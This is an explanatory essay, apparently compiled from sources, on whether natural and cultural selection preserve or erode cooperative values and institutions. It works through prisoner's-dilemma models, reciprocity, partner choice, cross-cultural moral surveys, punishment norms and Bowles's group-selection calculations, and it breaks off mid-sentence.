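# Does competition preserve or destroy cooperative values and institutions?

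## The question and the ideas it rests on

Selection is the process by which variants that survive better, or leave more copies of themselves, become more common. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, and other writers have since applied it to customs, businesses and governments. People have asked whether selection preserves or destroys cooperative values and institutions for about as long as Darwin's theory has existed, and lately they have also asked it about the long-term future. A cooperative value, in this debate, is a disposition to benefit other people, honor commitments to them or treat them fairly, at least partly for its own sake. A cooperative institution is a shared set of rules and sanctions that lets people gain from working together, such as a court, a guild or a norm against theft.

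Human nature gives evidence for both answers. People nurse the sick and jump into rivers to save strangers, and their motives for doing so evolved through millions of years of competition in which the losers left no descendants. The motives behind conquest and slavery evolved in the same way. Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, called slavery a great crime and added that even the most civilised nations had not thought it one until quite recently. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley wrote in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894) that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist."

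Writers about the future disagree in much the same way. The essayist Scott Alexander fears that unchecked competition will lead to a world with little of moral worth, while the economist Robin Hanson calls the present a "dream time", in which human impulses poorly suited to survival can still shape events. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Brian Tomasik (2013) cites both and presents the opposing argument that far-sighted altruists could compete for power as hard as anyone else.

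### What selection requires

The most widely cited statement of the conditions for selection is in *The Units of Selection* by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), which lists three. Individuals must differ (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential success), and offspring must resemble their parents (inheritance). Lewontin worded the third condition as a requirement that fitness itself be heritable, fitness being how well a variant survives and spreads in a given environment. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that this is too strict, because only the trait has to be heritable, not the advantage it brings. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer brings any advantage by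 then.

These conditions do not require genes. Lewontin observed that a population would evolve in the same way if children resembled their parents through cultural inheritance. The conditions do not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other. "Competition" therefore covers much more than fighting. In *Darwinian Morality*, a philosopher's survey of the subject, Wilson (2009) notes that many early readers took Darwin's "struggle" to mean war and the marketplace, although Darwin himself stressed open combat less than small advantages that an onlooker could not see.

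Customs meet the conditions fairly well. People learn them by teaching and imitation, and some customs make the people who follow them more likely to survive or become prominent, and so to be imitated. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd base their theory of cultural evolution, which *Trust and Cooperation* summarises, on this mechanism. The copying doesn't have to be accurate. On Godfrey-Smith's analysis, a copy only has to resemble its source more than it resembles a random member of the population, and selection can still occur when people create new variants on purpose. What helps a custom spread may not be good for the people who follow it. Tomasik describes ideas, songs and norms as competing for human attention, mostly without helping anyone to survive. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, could last only by winning converts.

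Firms and states fit the theory of natural selection less neatly than organisms do. Firms differ in how they hire, pay and deal with customers, their routines outlast the staff who follow them, and the unprofitable ones close. But firms and states seldom have anything like offspring. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which one type dies off faster than another and nothing reproduces, and concludes that such culling is only part of natural selection. Bankruptcy and conquest are culling. Natural selection among firms and states also requires copying, as when rivals adopt a successful firm's methods, employees leave to found similar companies, or a government borrows its neighbour's tax system. Because there are only about two hundred states, luck also affects the outcome more than it does among bacteria.

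Selection can also act on several levels at once, and in opposite directions. In Lewontin's example, a mutant particle in the fungus *Aspergillus* suppresses the normal particle inside the cell, but a fungus that carries only the mutant dies. Similarly, an employee can rise by taking credit for colleagues' work in a company that fails because everyone does so. Lewontin also warned that biologists in 1970 readily accepted selection on units other than the individual, with almost no direct evidence for it. Accepting such claims without evidence is even more tempting with institutions, because anyone can invent a story about how a surviving institution beat its rivals.

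The levels change at different speeds. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) compared 573 rates of change in human artefacts, such as arrowheads, pots and longhouses, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Change of either kind looks faster over short intervals, so Perreault fitted a model that accounts for the time between measurements. Over a month, both kinds of change were roughly 1%. Over a year, artefacts typically changed by 2.2% and bodies by 1.4%; over a thousand years, the figures were about 42% and 6%. Culture can change faster because people can improve what they have learned before they pass it on, and can learn from contemporaries as well as parents.

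That finding is about the dimensions of objects, and it would be rash to infer from it how fast a moral code can change. Even some objects change slowly. Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, and Perreault points to conformity and the punishment of deviants as causes of slow change. Farming and cities took thousands of years to spread, according to *Schrödinger's What is Life?*, whereas new electronic gadgets spread in months. Firms can open and close within a few years. States usually last much longer, but a legislature can copy a foreign law in a single session.

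### A contest that cooperators lose

The usual reason to expect selection to work against cooperation is a game theory model called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. They might be traders who can each send either sound goods or worthless ones. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), but both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

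Suppose a large population is half cooperators and half defectors, and everyone plays once against a random partner. A cooperator meets another cooperator half the time and a defector the other half, so it averages (3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.5 points. A defector averages (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3. If each type reproduces in proportion to its points and offspring behave as their parents did, cooperators contribute half of 1.5, or 0.75, to the next generation, and defectors contribute half of 3, or 1.5. The cooperators' share falls from one half to 0.75 ÷ 2.25, or one third, and it keeps falling in further rounds.

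| Round | Cooperators' share | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.53 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.19 | 1.25 | 1.18 |

Starting with more cooperators only delays this. If their share is *p*, cooperators average 3*p* points and defectors average 1 + 4*p*, so defectors are always ahead by 1 + *p*. In a population of only cooperators, each would earn 3 points, but a single defector entering it would earn 5.

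The defectors grow poorer too, and by the third round they earn far less than members of an all-cooperator population would. They still spread, because only their lead over the cooperators matters. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), the zoologist Richard Alexander made the same general point that success in natural selection has always been relative. Selection can therefore make everyone worse off, and no later step in the process reverses the loss.

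The result depends on the strong assumptions that partners meet at random and only once, that they know nothing of each other's past, and that nobody else rewards or punishes them. Few human dealings are like that, and when people can remember a cheat or refuse to deal with one, the calculation gives a different result.

### Three things that survival could mean

In the model, "cooperate" is the name of a move. The model leaves out players' motives and the effects on anyone outside the pair. Both matter outside the model, so the claim that cooperation survives competition can mean any of three things. It can mean that cooperative behaviour persists, with people still trading honestly and keeping agreements for whatever reason. It can mean that people still care about others for their own sake. Or it can mean that the benefits still reach strangers, foreigners, animals and others who can offer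 little in return.

People and animals can cooperate without caring about one another. In the introductory essay to *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley described the beehive as a society in which every member works for the good of the whole, but he doubted that bees have more than the barest rudiments of consciousness. If he was right, bees cooperate without concern for anyone. Similarly, a shopkeeper may be honest only because customers talk to one another, not because he cares about them.

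People can care sincerely about others in their own group and not about anyone outside it. Darwin wrote that early societies condemned murder, robbery and treachery within the tribe but not against outsiders. He repeated a report of an Indian Thug, a member of a band that preyed on travellers, who sincerely regretted having robbed and strangled fewer of them than his father had. The details deserve little trust, because Darwin relied on travellers' tales and shared many Victorian prejudices about the peoples in them. But partners in a slaving voyage could certainly be loyal friends. Tomasik expects a similar split in future. He thinks reciprocity among powerful agents will probably last, because it helps them succeed, while compassion for those with no power, such as animals, may not.

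Losing one of the three can put another at risk. Huxley thought that without sympathy, only the calculation of self-interest would restrain people, and he considered that a weak restraint. He noted that firm believers in hell commit acts for which they expect eternal punishment, yet hold back from acts that would offend their friends. If he was right, honest behaviour would not long outlast the feelings behind it. But it might last where courts and inspectors are good enough. Evidence from war, markets or computer simulations often settles only one of these matters, so each piece below has to be judged on all three.

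### Why "selected" does not mean "good"

The fact that a trait won in competition doesn't show that anyone should admire it. Wilson traces the general point to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that no statement about how things are can by itself entail how they ought to be. Huxley thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" had confused people because "fittest" sounds like "best". He wrote that if the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red.

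Huxley went further and set ethics against the struggle for existence. He thought that winning the struggle takes self-assertion, while goodness requires restraining oneself and helping others, and aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Society therefore makes moral progress by combating the struggle rather than imitating it. In his introductory essay, however, he granted that human society began as a product of the struggle, since families whose members stuck together did better than others, and that moral feeling still helps a society compete with other societies. Ethics and the struggle conflict within a society, where law and morals restrain the qualities that would help individuals win if the struggle were unchecked.

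Huxley also thought that restraint could go too far. Followed literally, the golden rule would forbid punishing a thief, since no thief wants punishment. He argued that people can live by the rule, even partly, only "under the protection of a society which repudiates it". He did not think the victory over the struggle for existence was secure, because a peaceful society grows until its members must again compete for the means of life. Some of his contemporaries favoured selective breeding of people as a remedy. He rejected it because he thought that nobody is wise enough to choose who should breed, and that people trained to discard the weak would have little sympathy left.

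Richard Alexander disputed the idea that morality runs contrary to natural selection. He saw moral rules as compromises and enforceable contracts among individuals whose interests never quite coincide, which is what a biologist would expect evolved creatures to produce. He and Huxley disagreed less than it seems, since both believed that moral feelings had evolved and both refused to infer what ought to be from what biology finds. They differed over how much effort it takes to sustain those feelings, which depends on the circumstances in which people compete.

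Darwin's account was more hopeful. He proposed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed far enough. Hunger and the desire for revenge are strong but brief, while the wish for company and approval is always there. An animal that can remember will therefore regret giving in to the brief desire. Darwin imagined that a swallow who flew south and left her chicks to die would suffer agonies of remorse if she had a human memory. Language then lets the community tell its members what it expects of them, and habit makes it easier for them to comply.

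This explains why people have a conscience, but not why it should be gentle. Darwin wrote that if people lived exactly as hive bees do, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely find some milder answer to overpopulation. Darwin doubted it, given how many human societies had resorted to killing infants.

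Even so, Darwin expected sympathy to spread. As tribes merged into nations, people would reason that they should extend their sympathy to all their compatriots. Only "an artificial barrier" would then keep it from reaching all races, and in time it would extend to animals. Competition plays very little part in this expansion. Darwin wrote that kindness to animals, like temperance, probably took hold through habit, teaching and example, and owed little or nothing to the success of kind individuals in the struggle for life. His forecast that "virtue will be triumphant" rested partly on the hope that good habits would become hereditary. Geneticists have since abandoned the idea that children inherit their parents' acquired habits in that way, so the spread of sympathy would have to depend on teaching and example.

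## Why selection can favour friendship and fairness between individuals

When strangers meet only once, defectors receive as much help as cooperators do but give none, so they do better. Cooperation can spread if something directs help towards the people who give it. Kinship, repeated dealings, reputation and the freedom to choose partners can all do this without any competition between groups.

### Relatives, repeat partners and reputations

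In the 1960s the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives will spread. If helping lowers the helper's fitness by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*, the gene spreads when *rb* > *c*, a condition known as Hamilton's rule. Here *r* is relatedness, the probability that two individuals share a gene by descent, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 4, *rb* is 2 for siblings and 0.5 for cousins, so a gene for helping siblings spreads and a gene for helping cousins dies out.

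Relatives matter in this calculation because they are more likely than strangers to share the disposition to help. Anything else that brings similar individuals together can have a similar effect. Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, proved that selfishness is unstable in their model if people meet their own type even slightly more often than by chance. The stable type gives some weight to acting as it would want everyone to act. But that weight matches the degree of this sorting, so it is close to zero where people mix almost at random.

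Unrelated people can cooperate if they expect to meet again. Let *w* be the probability of another round after each one, and suppose that people play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. Two such players each earn *b* − *c* per round for an average of 1/(1 − *w*) rounds. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat players do better with each other than a defector does with them if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. With a cost *c* of 1 and a benefit *b* of 4, the chance of meeting again must be above one quarter. At one half, the tit-for-tat players average 6 points against the defector's 4. At one fifth, they average only 3.75, which is less than the defector gets.

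Real players make mistakes, and a single accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations between two tit-for-tat players. A more generous version, which sometimes cooperates after the other player defects, avoids this. The best rate of forgiveness in the standard model is 1 − *c*/*b*, or three times in four with the numbers above, so selection can favour players who forgive often.

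The same logic applies to people who may never meet again if they know each other's reputations. Let *q* be the probability of knowing how someone has treated others, and suppose that cooperators help everyone except known defectors. Among cooperators, a cooperator earns *b* − *c*, while a defector earns *b*(1 − *q*) because only those who don't know about him help him. Cooperation is stable if *q* > *c*/*b*, which is again one quarter in the example. Gossip in a village raises *q*, and moving to a city where nobody knows the newcomer lowers it.

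Much depends on what earns a good reputation. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes computer models in which selection and mutation led to a simple rule. Helping a good person or refusing to help a bad one earns a good reputation, while refusing to help a good person or helping a bad one earns a bad reputation. The rule allows quick punishment and quick forgiveness. It also means that people who help an outcast out of pity risk becoming outcasts themselves.

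People seem to use all these routes. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* summarises earlier research in which kinship was an important predictor of who helps whom, but help extended well beyond kin, and reciprocity and reputation mattered about as much as kinship.

The models explain how reciprocity lasts better than how it began. A lone reciprocator in a population of defectors helps each new partner once, is never repaid, and does worse than everyone around it. *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1996) proposes a solution. Animals constantly do things that happen to help others at no loss to themselves, as when someone who knows the way back to camp lets a lost companion follow. If the companion rewards this even slightly, the guide has a reason to do it again, and an exchange of favours can grow without anyone making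 a sacrifice first.

This route works only for animals that can sort their own actions by their effects on others, because otherwise the guide cannot tell what the reward was for. Tooby and Cosmides suspected that few species have this ability. They also pointed out that it allows threats and revenge, since an animal that understands which of its actions hurt others can be punished for them. On their account, extortion and cooperation both grew from this ability.

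### The banker's paradox

Exchange would have served early humans poorly when they most needed help, because someone who is badly hurt or ill may never be able to return the favour. Tooby and Cosmides compared this with the complaint that banks lend only to people who do not need the money. Someone who helped others only to get help in return would pass over a hunter-gatherer with a broken leg and help someone healthier.

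Not every misfortune has this effect. Holding out a branch to a drowning man takes little effort and restores him at once, so helping him is an excellent investment. Nursing someone through months of dangerous illness takes a lot of effort and may fail. Yet people do nurse their friends, and many are offended by the idea that they do it in the hope of getting something in return.

Tooby and Cosmides's solution is that people become hard to replace. Suppose one companion brings in the most meat, but several others could supply nearly as much, while a second brings in less but is the only person who speaks the neighbours' language. If both fall ill, the group has more reason to save the interpreter. Selection should therefore have made people want to be valued for what is distinctive about them, to develop skills that others lack, and to be in groups where those skills are scarce. It should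 also have made them jealous of newcomers with the same skills and ready to drive those newcomers away.

Two people can then strengthen each other's concern. If an unmarried aunt would give up everything for her nephew, her survival matters to him, whatever her reason for caring. Once she sees that he has a stake in her survival, he becomes more valuable to her. Tooby and Cosmides thought that a slight liking could grow into a deep attachment in this way, particularly between people with few other friends.

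They also argued that friendship involves competition for a limited number of places. Nobody can be in two camps at once, so each person has time for only a few close friends and does best to choose them well. Good candidates include people who understand one another easily, want the same things, or are useful to have around even when they are not trying to help. A friend who gives too little may gradually lose his place to others, even if he is never caught cheating. Under those conditions, people benefit from enjoying helping their friends without keeping track of favours, because a reputation for enjoying it helps make them worth choosing.

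People insist on immediate repayment mainly when they don't trust each other much, which may be why selling a car to a friend feels awkward. They also learn who their true friends are when they are in trouble. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that people living safe modern lives have few chances to find this out, so those with many pleasant acquaintances can still wonder whether anyone would stand by them.

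The theory fits much of ordinary experience, but several other theories would too, and Tooby and Cosmides knew of no experiments on the specific traits they predicted. If they are right, selection produced concern for others that is real but selective. People with nothing unusual to offer would have been the most likely to be left behind, and the jealousy that protects a friendship would be part of the same adaptation as the affection.

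### Fair shares when partners can leave

The freedom to choose partners may also explain why people care about fairness. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued this in *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013). If equally skilled hunters work in pairs and each pair brings home 10 kilos of meat, a hunter who offers his partner 3 kilos will lose him to someone who offers 4, and that person will lose him to someone who offers 5. Nobody gains by offering more, since a hunter who gives away 6 could find another partner who would let him keep 5. If one hunter is twice as productive as the rest, he has better offers elsewhere and can ask for a larger share. Under these conditions, only bargains in which people receive roughly what they contribute will last.

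People could also reach such bargains by calculating their own interest. But Baumard, André and Sperber argued that a sincere sense of fairness serves a person better, because partners look for someone reliable, and a person who is fair only out of self-interest will eventually misjudge when fairness is to their advantage.

The argument holds only if partners can leave. In the hunting example, a man with nobody else to hunt with would have to accept 1 kilo if the alternative were starving. Slaves, serfs and workers in a town with one employer are in a similar position, so partner choice gives the stronger side little reason to treat them fairly. It gives even less protection to animals and others who have nothing to offer in return.

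### Why sincere feeling can outdo calculation

A clever enough egoist could follow all the rules above, helping his relatives, repaying favours, protecting his good name and cultivating useful friends, without caring about any of them. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that such a man would be at a disadvantage, because other people could not rely on him once cheating became worthwhile. Frank saw love as a visible commitment. A person in love will not leave when someone richer or better-looking comes along, and others can see this, so he is a safer person to marry. Critics replied that evolution could just as well produce people who fall in love but soon fall out of it.

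Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain the advantage of sincerity differently. They begin by observing that people warm to a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and are warier of one who first asks how long it is. Their model is a repeated game between two players, here called the helper and the partner, and each round has four steps.

1. Chance sets how much the helper would gain by letting the partner down. The temptation is low (*L*) with probability *p* and high (*H*) otherwise, and the amount is sealed in an envelope.
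2. The helper decides whether to open the envelope.
3. The helper cooperates, which earns her *a* and benefits the partner, or defects, which earns her *L* or *H* and harms the partner. Both temptations are larger than *a*.
4. The partner, who has seen whether she looked and what she did, stays or leaves. If he stays, there is another round with probability *w*.

Hoffman and colleagues assumed that the temptation to defect is usually low, but that defection harms the partner so much that he would rather have no helper than one who cooperates only when temptation is low.

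Lasting cooperation is worth *a*/(1 − *w*) to the helper. If she opens the envelope each time and the partner leaves only when she defects, she will keep cooperating only if *a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *H*, because sooner or later she will find the high temptation inside. If the partner leaves whenever she looks, the condition is easier to meet:

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pL* + (1 − *p*)*H*

The right-hand side is the average temptation. Looking now ends the relationship whatever the helper does next, so if she looks, she might as well defect. Before she opens the envelope, she doesn't know how large the temptation will be, so she can expect only the average.

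Suppose cooperation earns a helper 1 point a round and the chance of another round is 0.8, so the relationship is worth 5 points. The temptation to betray her partner is 2 points in 80% of rounds and 12 in the rest. A helper who looks at the temptation before deciding will betray her partner the first time it is 12. But the average temptation is only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4, which is less than the relationship is worth, so a helper who never looks does better by cooperating and can be trusted.

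The players need not work this out, because successful strategies can spread by learning or reproduction. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated this process from 10,000 random starting mixtures and over 50 values of *a*. Some populations settled on cooperation without looking, and some on a mixture of helpers who looked and helpers who did not. Others ended with every helper defecting and partners leaving, which is stable whatever the payoffs. Selection can favour sincerity in this model, but the outcome depends partly on the starting mixture.

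The model requires only that people cannot weigh up the costs while appearing not to. It does not require love to bind anyone's future conduct, so it avoids the objection to Frank. The requirement has some support, since deliberation slows people down, widens their pupils and prompts them to ask revealing questions. In one experiment that Hoffman and colleagues cite, readers thought better of people who returned a lost wallet at once than of people who hesitated first. In another, people took offence when a close friend repaid a kindness immediately, but not when a stranger did. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that people cannot learn to display love while counting the costs.

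Repetition is not essential either. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) presents a version of the game in which the players meet only once. In this version, people who do not look at the payoffs make more attractive partners, which connects the idea to partner choice.

These models come closer than reciprocity does to explaining why people care about others for their own sake. They also imply that caring should bring no advantage under some conditions. If temptations are never large compared with the value of the relationship, or if betrayal does little harm, people can safely deal with a partner who weighs self-interest before cooperating, as many do in business. And if people can secretly weigh what they would lose by helping, they no longer benefit from not doing so. Hoffman and colleagues extended their argument to anger, which they described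 as punishing without looking. A person known to take revenge however much it harms them will deter attacks, so the conditions that favour devoted friendship can also favour relentless revenge.

### Bonds in other species

If selection favours friendship for the reasons above, something like it should have evolved more than once. Vampire bats live on blood and starve within a few days if they fail to feed, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that has not. In *Food sharing in vampire bats* (2013), Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson fasted 20 captive bats individually and observed food sharing on 48 days over two years. The amount that one bat had received from another predicted how much it gave in return far better than relatedness did. Donors also started the feeding more often than hungry bats did, so pestering does not explain the sharing.

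Reindeer mothers sometimes nurse one another's calves. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity and generalized reciprocity decision rules* reports signs that mothers help those who have helped them, and that mothers who have received help from anyone become more likely to help others.

In *Social bonds of female baboons enhance infant survival* (2003), Joan Silk, Susan Alberts and Jeanne Altmann analysed 16 years of records on baboons in Amboseli, Kenya, and found that the infants of more sociable mothers were more likely to live, whatever the mother's rank. Silk and other colleagues later found that female baboons in Botswana with strong, stable bonds lived longer. These findings do not isolate the effect of friendship, because healthy females may be better at keeping companions and many of the closest bonds are between relatives. But bats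 and monkeys are distantly related and live very differently, so lasting bonds probably do not depend on some peculiarity of human history.

Harm has evolved even more often. Tooby and Cosmides explained that there are countless ways to damage a body and very few ways to improve it. A tiny puncture in the heart can kill, while helping another animal requires knowing what it needs. They therefore expected adaptations for aggression to be common and adaptations for helping others to be rare.

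### Moral judgements in sixty societies

If morality consists largely of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, people in every society should approve of behaviour that solves those problems. To test this, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, derived seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from game theory and looked for a society that condemned any of them.

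The researchers took a standard sample of 60 societies in six regions from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' reports. For each society the archive holds at least 1,200 pages, including work by someone who lived there for more than a year and knew the language. Searches for passages about ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all, and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 that seemed relevant. Of these, 761 paragraphs contained 962 moral judgements of the seven kinds of behaviour, and 961 were favourable.

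| Behaviour | Favourable judgements | Societies where found (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 218 | 54 |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 17 | 9 |

The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief did not fear his victims. Seven other paragraphs on Chuuk recorded respect for property.

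The near-unanimity is impressive but a little easier to achieve than it looks. A mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and few ethnographers would describe a people who thought loyalty was bad. The readers agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences, and poorly on fairness, because the third reader had counted sharing of any kind. On the other hand, more of the seven values turned up in societies with fuller records, so some gaps in the table probably reflect thin records. Societies also borrow customs from their neighbours and inherit them from common ancestors, so the 60 societies are not fully independent, although Curry and colleagues chose a sample designed to reduce this problem.

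How Curry and colleagues defined cooperation matters more for the question of whether selection preserves good values. The readers' list of examples included avenging a relative's death, favouring members of one's own group and going to war to defend it. The example of respecting property was to avoid stealing "from your group at least". A society could therefore score on most of the seven values while regularly raiding its neighbours. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held each value or which came first in a conflict, though they had the impression that family outranked the group in some societies and the reverse in others. They suggested that fairness was rare in the records partly because people in these societies rarely dealt with mobile strangers of equal status.

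Alfano, Cheong and Curry later extended the survey in *Moral universals* (2024), using software to count morally relevant words in the archive's accounts of 256 societies. They again found most of the seven values in most societies. This makes it less likely that the original result came from an unusual sample, but counting words is less precise than reading paragraphs, and it has the same difficulty with loyalty that excludes outsiders.

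In one of several critical comments published with the paper by Curry and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would count as evidence against their theory. He pointed out that people also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, which seem to have little to do with cooperation. He thought that hitting someone without provocation might be closer to the core of morality than respect for property. Curry and colleagues answered that people judge violence by whether it serves cooperation, condemning assault but approving of punishment and self-defence. They conceded that nobody yet understood sexual morality well.

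Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban objected that moral rules often make people worse off. Their example was bans on selling kidneys, which they said prevent exchanges that both sides want. They also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and then divided their joint earnings. The player who had worked more thought a proportional split was fairer, while the other preferred equal shares. People everywhere may value fairness but still choose the version that earns them the most.

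### Punishment can sustain almost any norm

Reciprocity works best between pairs. In a large group, refusing to cooperate with one cheat also hurts everyone else in the joint project, so groups usually rely on penalties aimed at the offender, such as fines, beatings or exclusion. This raises the question of why anyone punishes. Henrich and Boyd (2001) noted that punishers benefit the whole group, and that people who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can exploit them. The group could punish those who fail to punish, but people could leave that to others too.

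Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, examined a strategy in which people follow a norm, punish those who break it and also punish those who fail to punish. They found that this strategy can be stable in a large group if the penalties are heavy enough, and that it can sustain any costly behaviour, whether or not the behaviour benefits anyone.

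Suppose people lose 1 point by following a norm, 5 by being punished for breaking it, and half a point by punishing an offender. Anyone who lets an offender off is also punished and loses 5. People then lose less by obeying the norm than by breaking it, and less by punishing offenders than by letting them off. Once everyone obeys, there is hardly anyone to punish, so people lose almost nothing by enforcing the norm. These losses are the same whether the norm forbids poisoning the well or requires every family to ruin itself on funerals. Even if every member privately thinks the funerals absurd, the first to say so and act on it will be punished.

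People may escape a norm of expensive funerals if they can leave for a group with cheaper ones, or if they can talk safely and agree to stop together. Many people in history could do neither. Even a norm that benefits every member of a group can be bad for outsiders. Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment*, give the example of war, in which people cooperate to harm another group.

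The penalties that keep people honest can therefore also keep them cruel or wasteful, and the mechanisms that act on individuals do not ensure that a group will settle on the better norm. If competition does favour better norms, it must do so in some other way, perhaps because groups with some norms outcompete groups with others.

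## How rivalry between groups strengthens cooperation inside them

Darwin thought that wars between tribes had helped spread moral feeling. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he imagined two tribes that lived in the same country and differed mainly in character. He expected the tribe with more members who were brave, sympathetic and faithful to conquer the other. A tribe whose members would sacrifice themselves for the common good, he wrote, "would be victorious over most other tribes; and this would be natural selection".

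Darwin also saw a difficulty with this argument. The bravest men fight at the front and die in larger numbers than other men, so they leave fewer children to inherit their courage. He therefore doubted that natural selection could make such men more common within a tribe, and suggested that they had become more common through learning. People learned that those who gave help usually received it, and they loved praise and dreaded blame. A man who risked his life for glory might do more good by his example than by having children like himself.

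In *Human Evolution and the Origin of War*, van der Dennen (1999) traces part of the argument to the journalist Walter Bagehot, who believed that the most united and obedient tribes won wars. The philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that fighting abroad and cooperating at home had given people two moral codes, a "code of amity" for their own society and a "code of enmity" for everyone else.

### How cooperators can lose in every group but gain overall

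Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 80 cooperators in group A and 20 in group B. Each person's fitness (number of offspring) is 1 plus twice the cooperators' share of the group. Cooperators have 0.2 less because helping others reduces their own fitness. In group A, a defector has 2.6 offspring and a cooperator 2.4. In group B, the figures are 1.4 and 1.2.

Group A's cooperators leave 192 offspring and its defectors 52, so the cooperators' share falls from 80% to about 79%. In group B it falls from 20% to about 18%. But group A now has 244 members and group B only 136. Cooperators make up 216 of the 380 offspring, so their share of the whole population rises from 50% to about 57%.

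In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the two effects. The economist Samuel Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, used it to study war. For an example as simple as this one, it can take the form:

*W*Δ*p* = *Bg* − *Nc*

*W* is the average fitness of the whole population (380 ÷ 200 = 1.9), and Δ*p* is the change in the cooperators' share. *B* is the variance between groups. Each group's share is 0.3 away from the overall share of 0.5, so *B* is 0.3² = 0.09. The difference in average fitness between a group of only cooperators (2.8) and a group of only defectors (1) is *g*, or 1.8. *N* is the variance within each group, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and *c* is the 0.2 that a cooperator loses.

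Competition between the groups therefore adds 0.09 × 1.8 = 0.162, and competition inside them subtracts 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. Dividing the remaining 0.13 by 1.9 gives the rise of about 7 percentage points.

The result depends on how much the groups differ. In the example, 36% of the variance lies between the groups (0.09 of 0.25), and cooperators would gain whenever that share exceeded 10%. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold if the share replaces relatedness, since each cooperator loses 0.2 and adds 2 to the group's total fitness, and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Biologists dispute whether Hamilton's rule always agrees with the group-based calculation, but it does when costs and benefits simply add up, as they do here.

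Real groups of foragers, people who live by hunting and gathering, differ much less in their genes. The median of the estimates Bowles collected is 7.5%, and at that level the cooperators in the example would lose. Customs that reduce *c*, the disadvantage of helping, can change this. For instance, if successful hunters have to share their meat with everyone, a hunter gains less by being selfish. If sharing halved *c* to 0.1, the threshold would fall to 5%, and the cooperators would gain.

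Bowles had proposed in 2006 that food sharing and similar levelling customs helped altruism evolve in this way. The anthropologist Robert Boyd, quoted in Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, thought levelling could explain why altruism lasts but was not yet sure it could explain how altruism began.

### Why the gain does not last

If the two groups stay separate and nothing limits their growth, the cooperators' success is temporary.

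| Generation | Cooperators in group A | Cooperators in group B | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 18% | 57% |
| 5 | 73% | 10% | 70% |
| 10 | 63% | 4% | 63% |
| 20 | 38% | under 1% | 38% |
| 30 | 13% | under 1% | 13% |

By the fifth generation, group A makes up 96% of the population. Group B is then too small for group A to gain much more by outgrowing it, while defectors keep gaining inside group A. Migration would speed up the decline in cooperation by making the groups more alike.

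Cooperators can keep gaining only if something keeps restoring the differences between groups. Small groups that break up and re-form will differ by chance, but large ones will hardly differ. Groups can also die out and leave their land to others. If the more cooperative groups usually win and then split to fill the losers' territory, their victories replace less cooperative groups with more cooperative ones.

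### Whether foragers fought enough

Bowles worked out how common and how deadly such conflicts would have to be. In each generation of his model, a group has a probability *k* of a decisive fight with another group. The winners take the losers' land and divide into two groups, and the losers disappear. Altruism can spread if it costs an individual less than *C*, measured in lost fitness:

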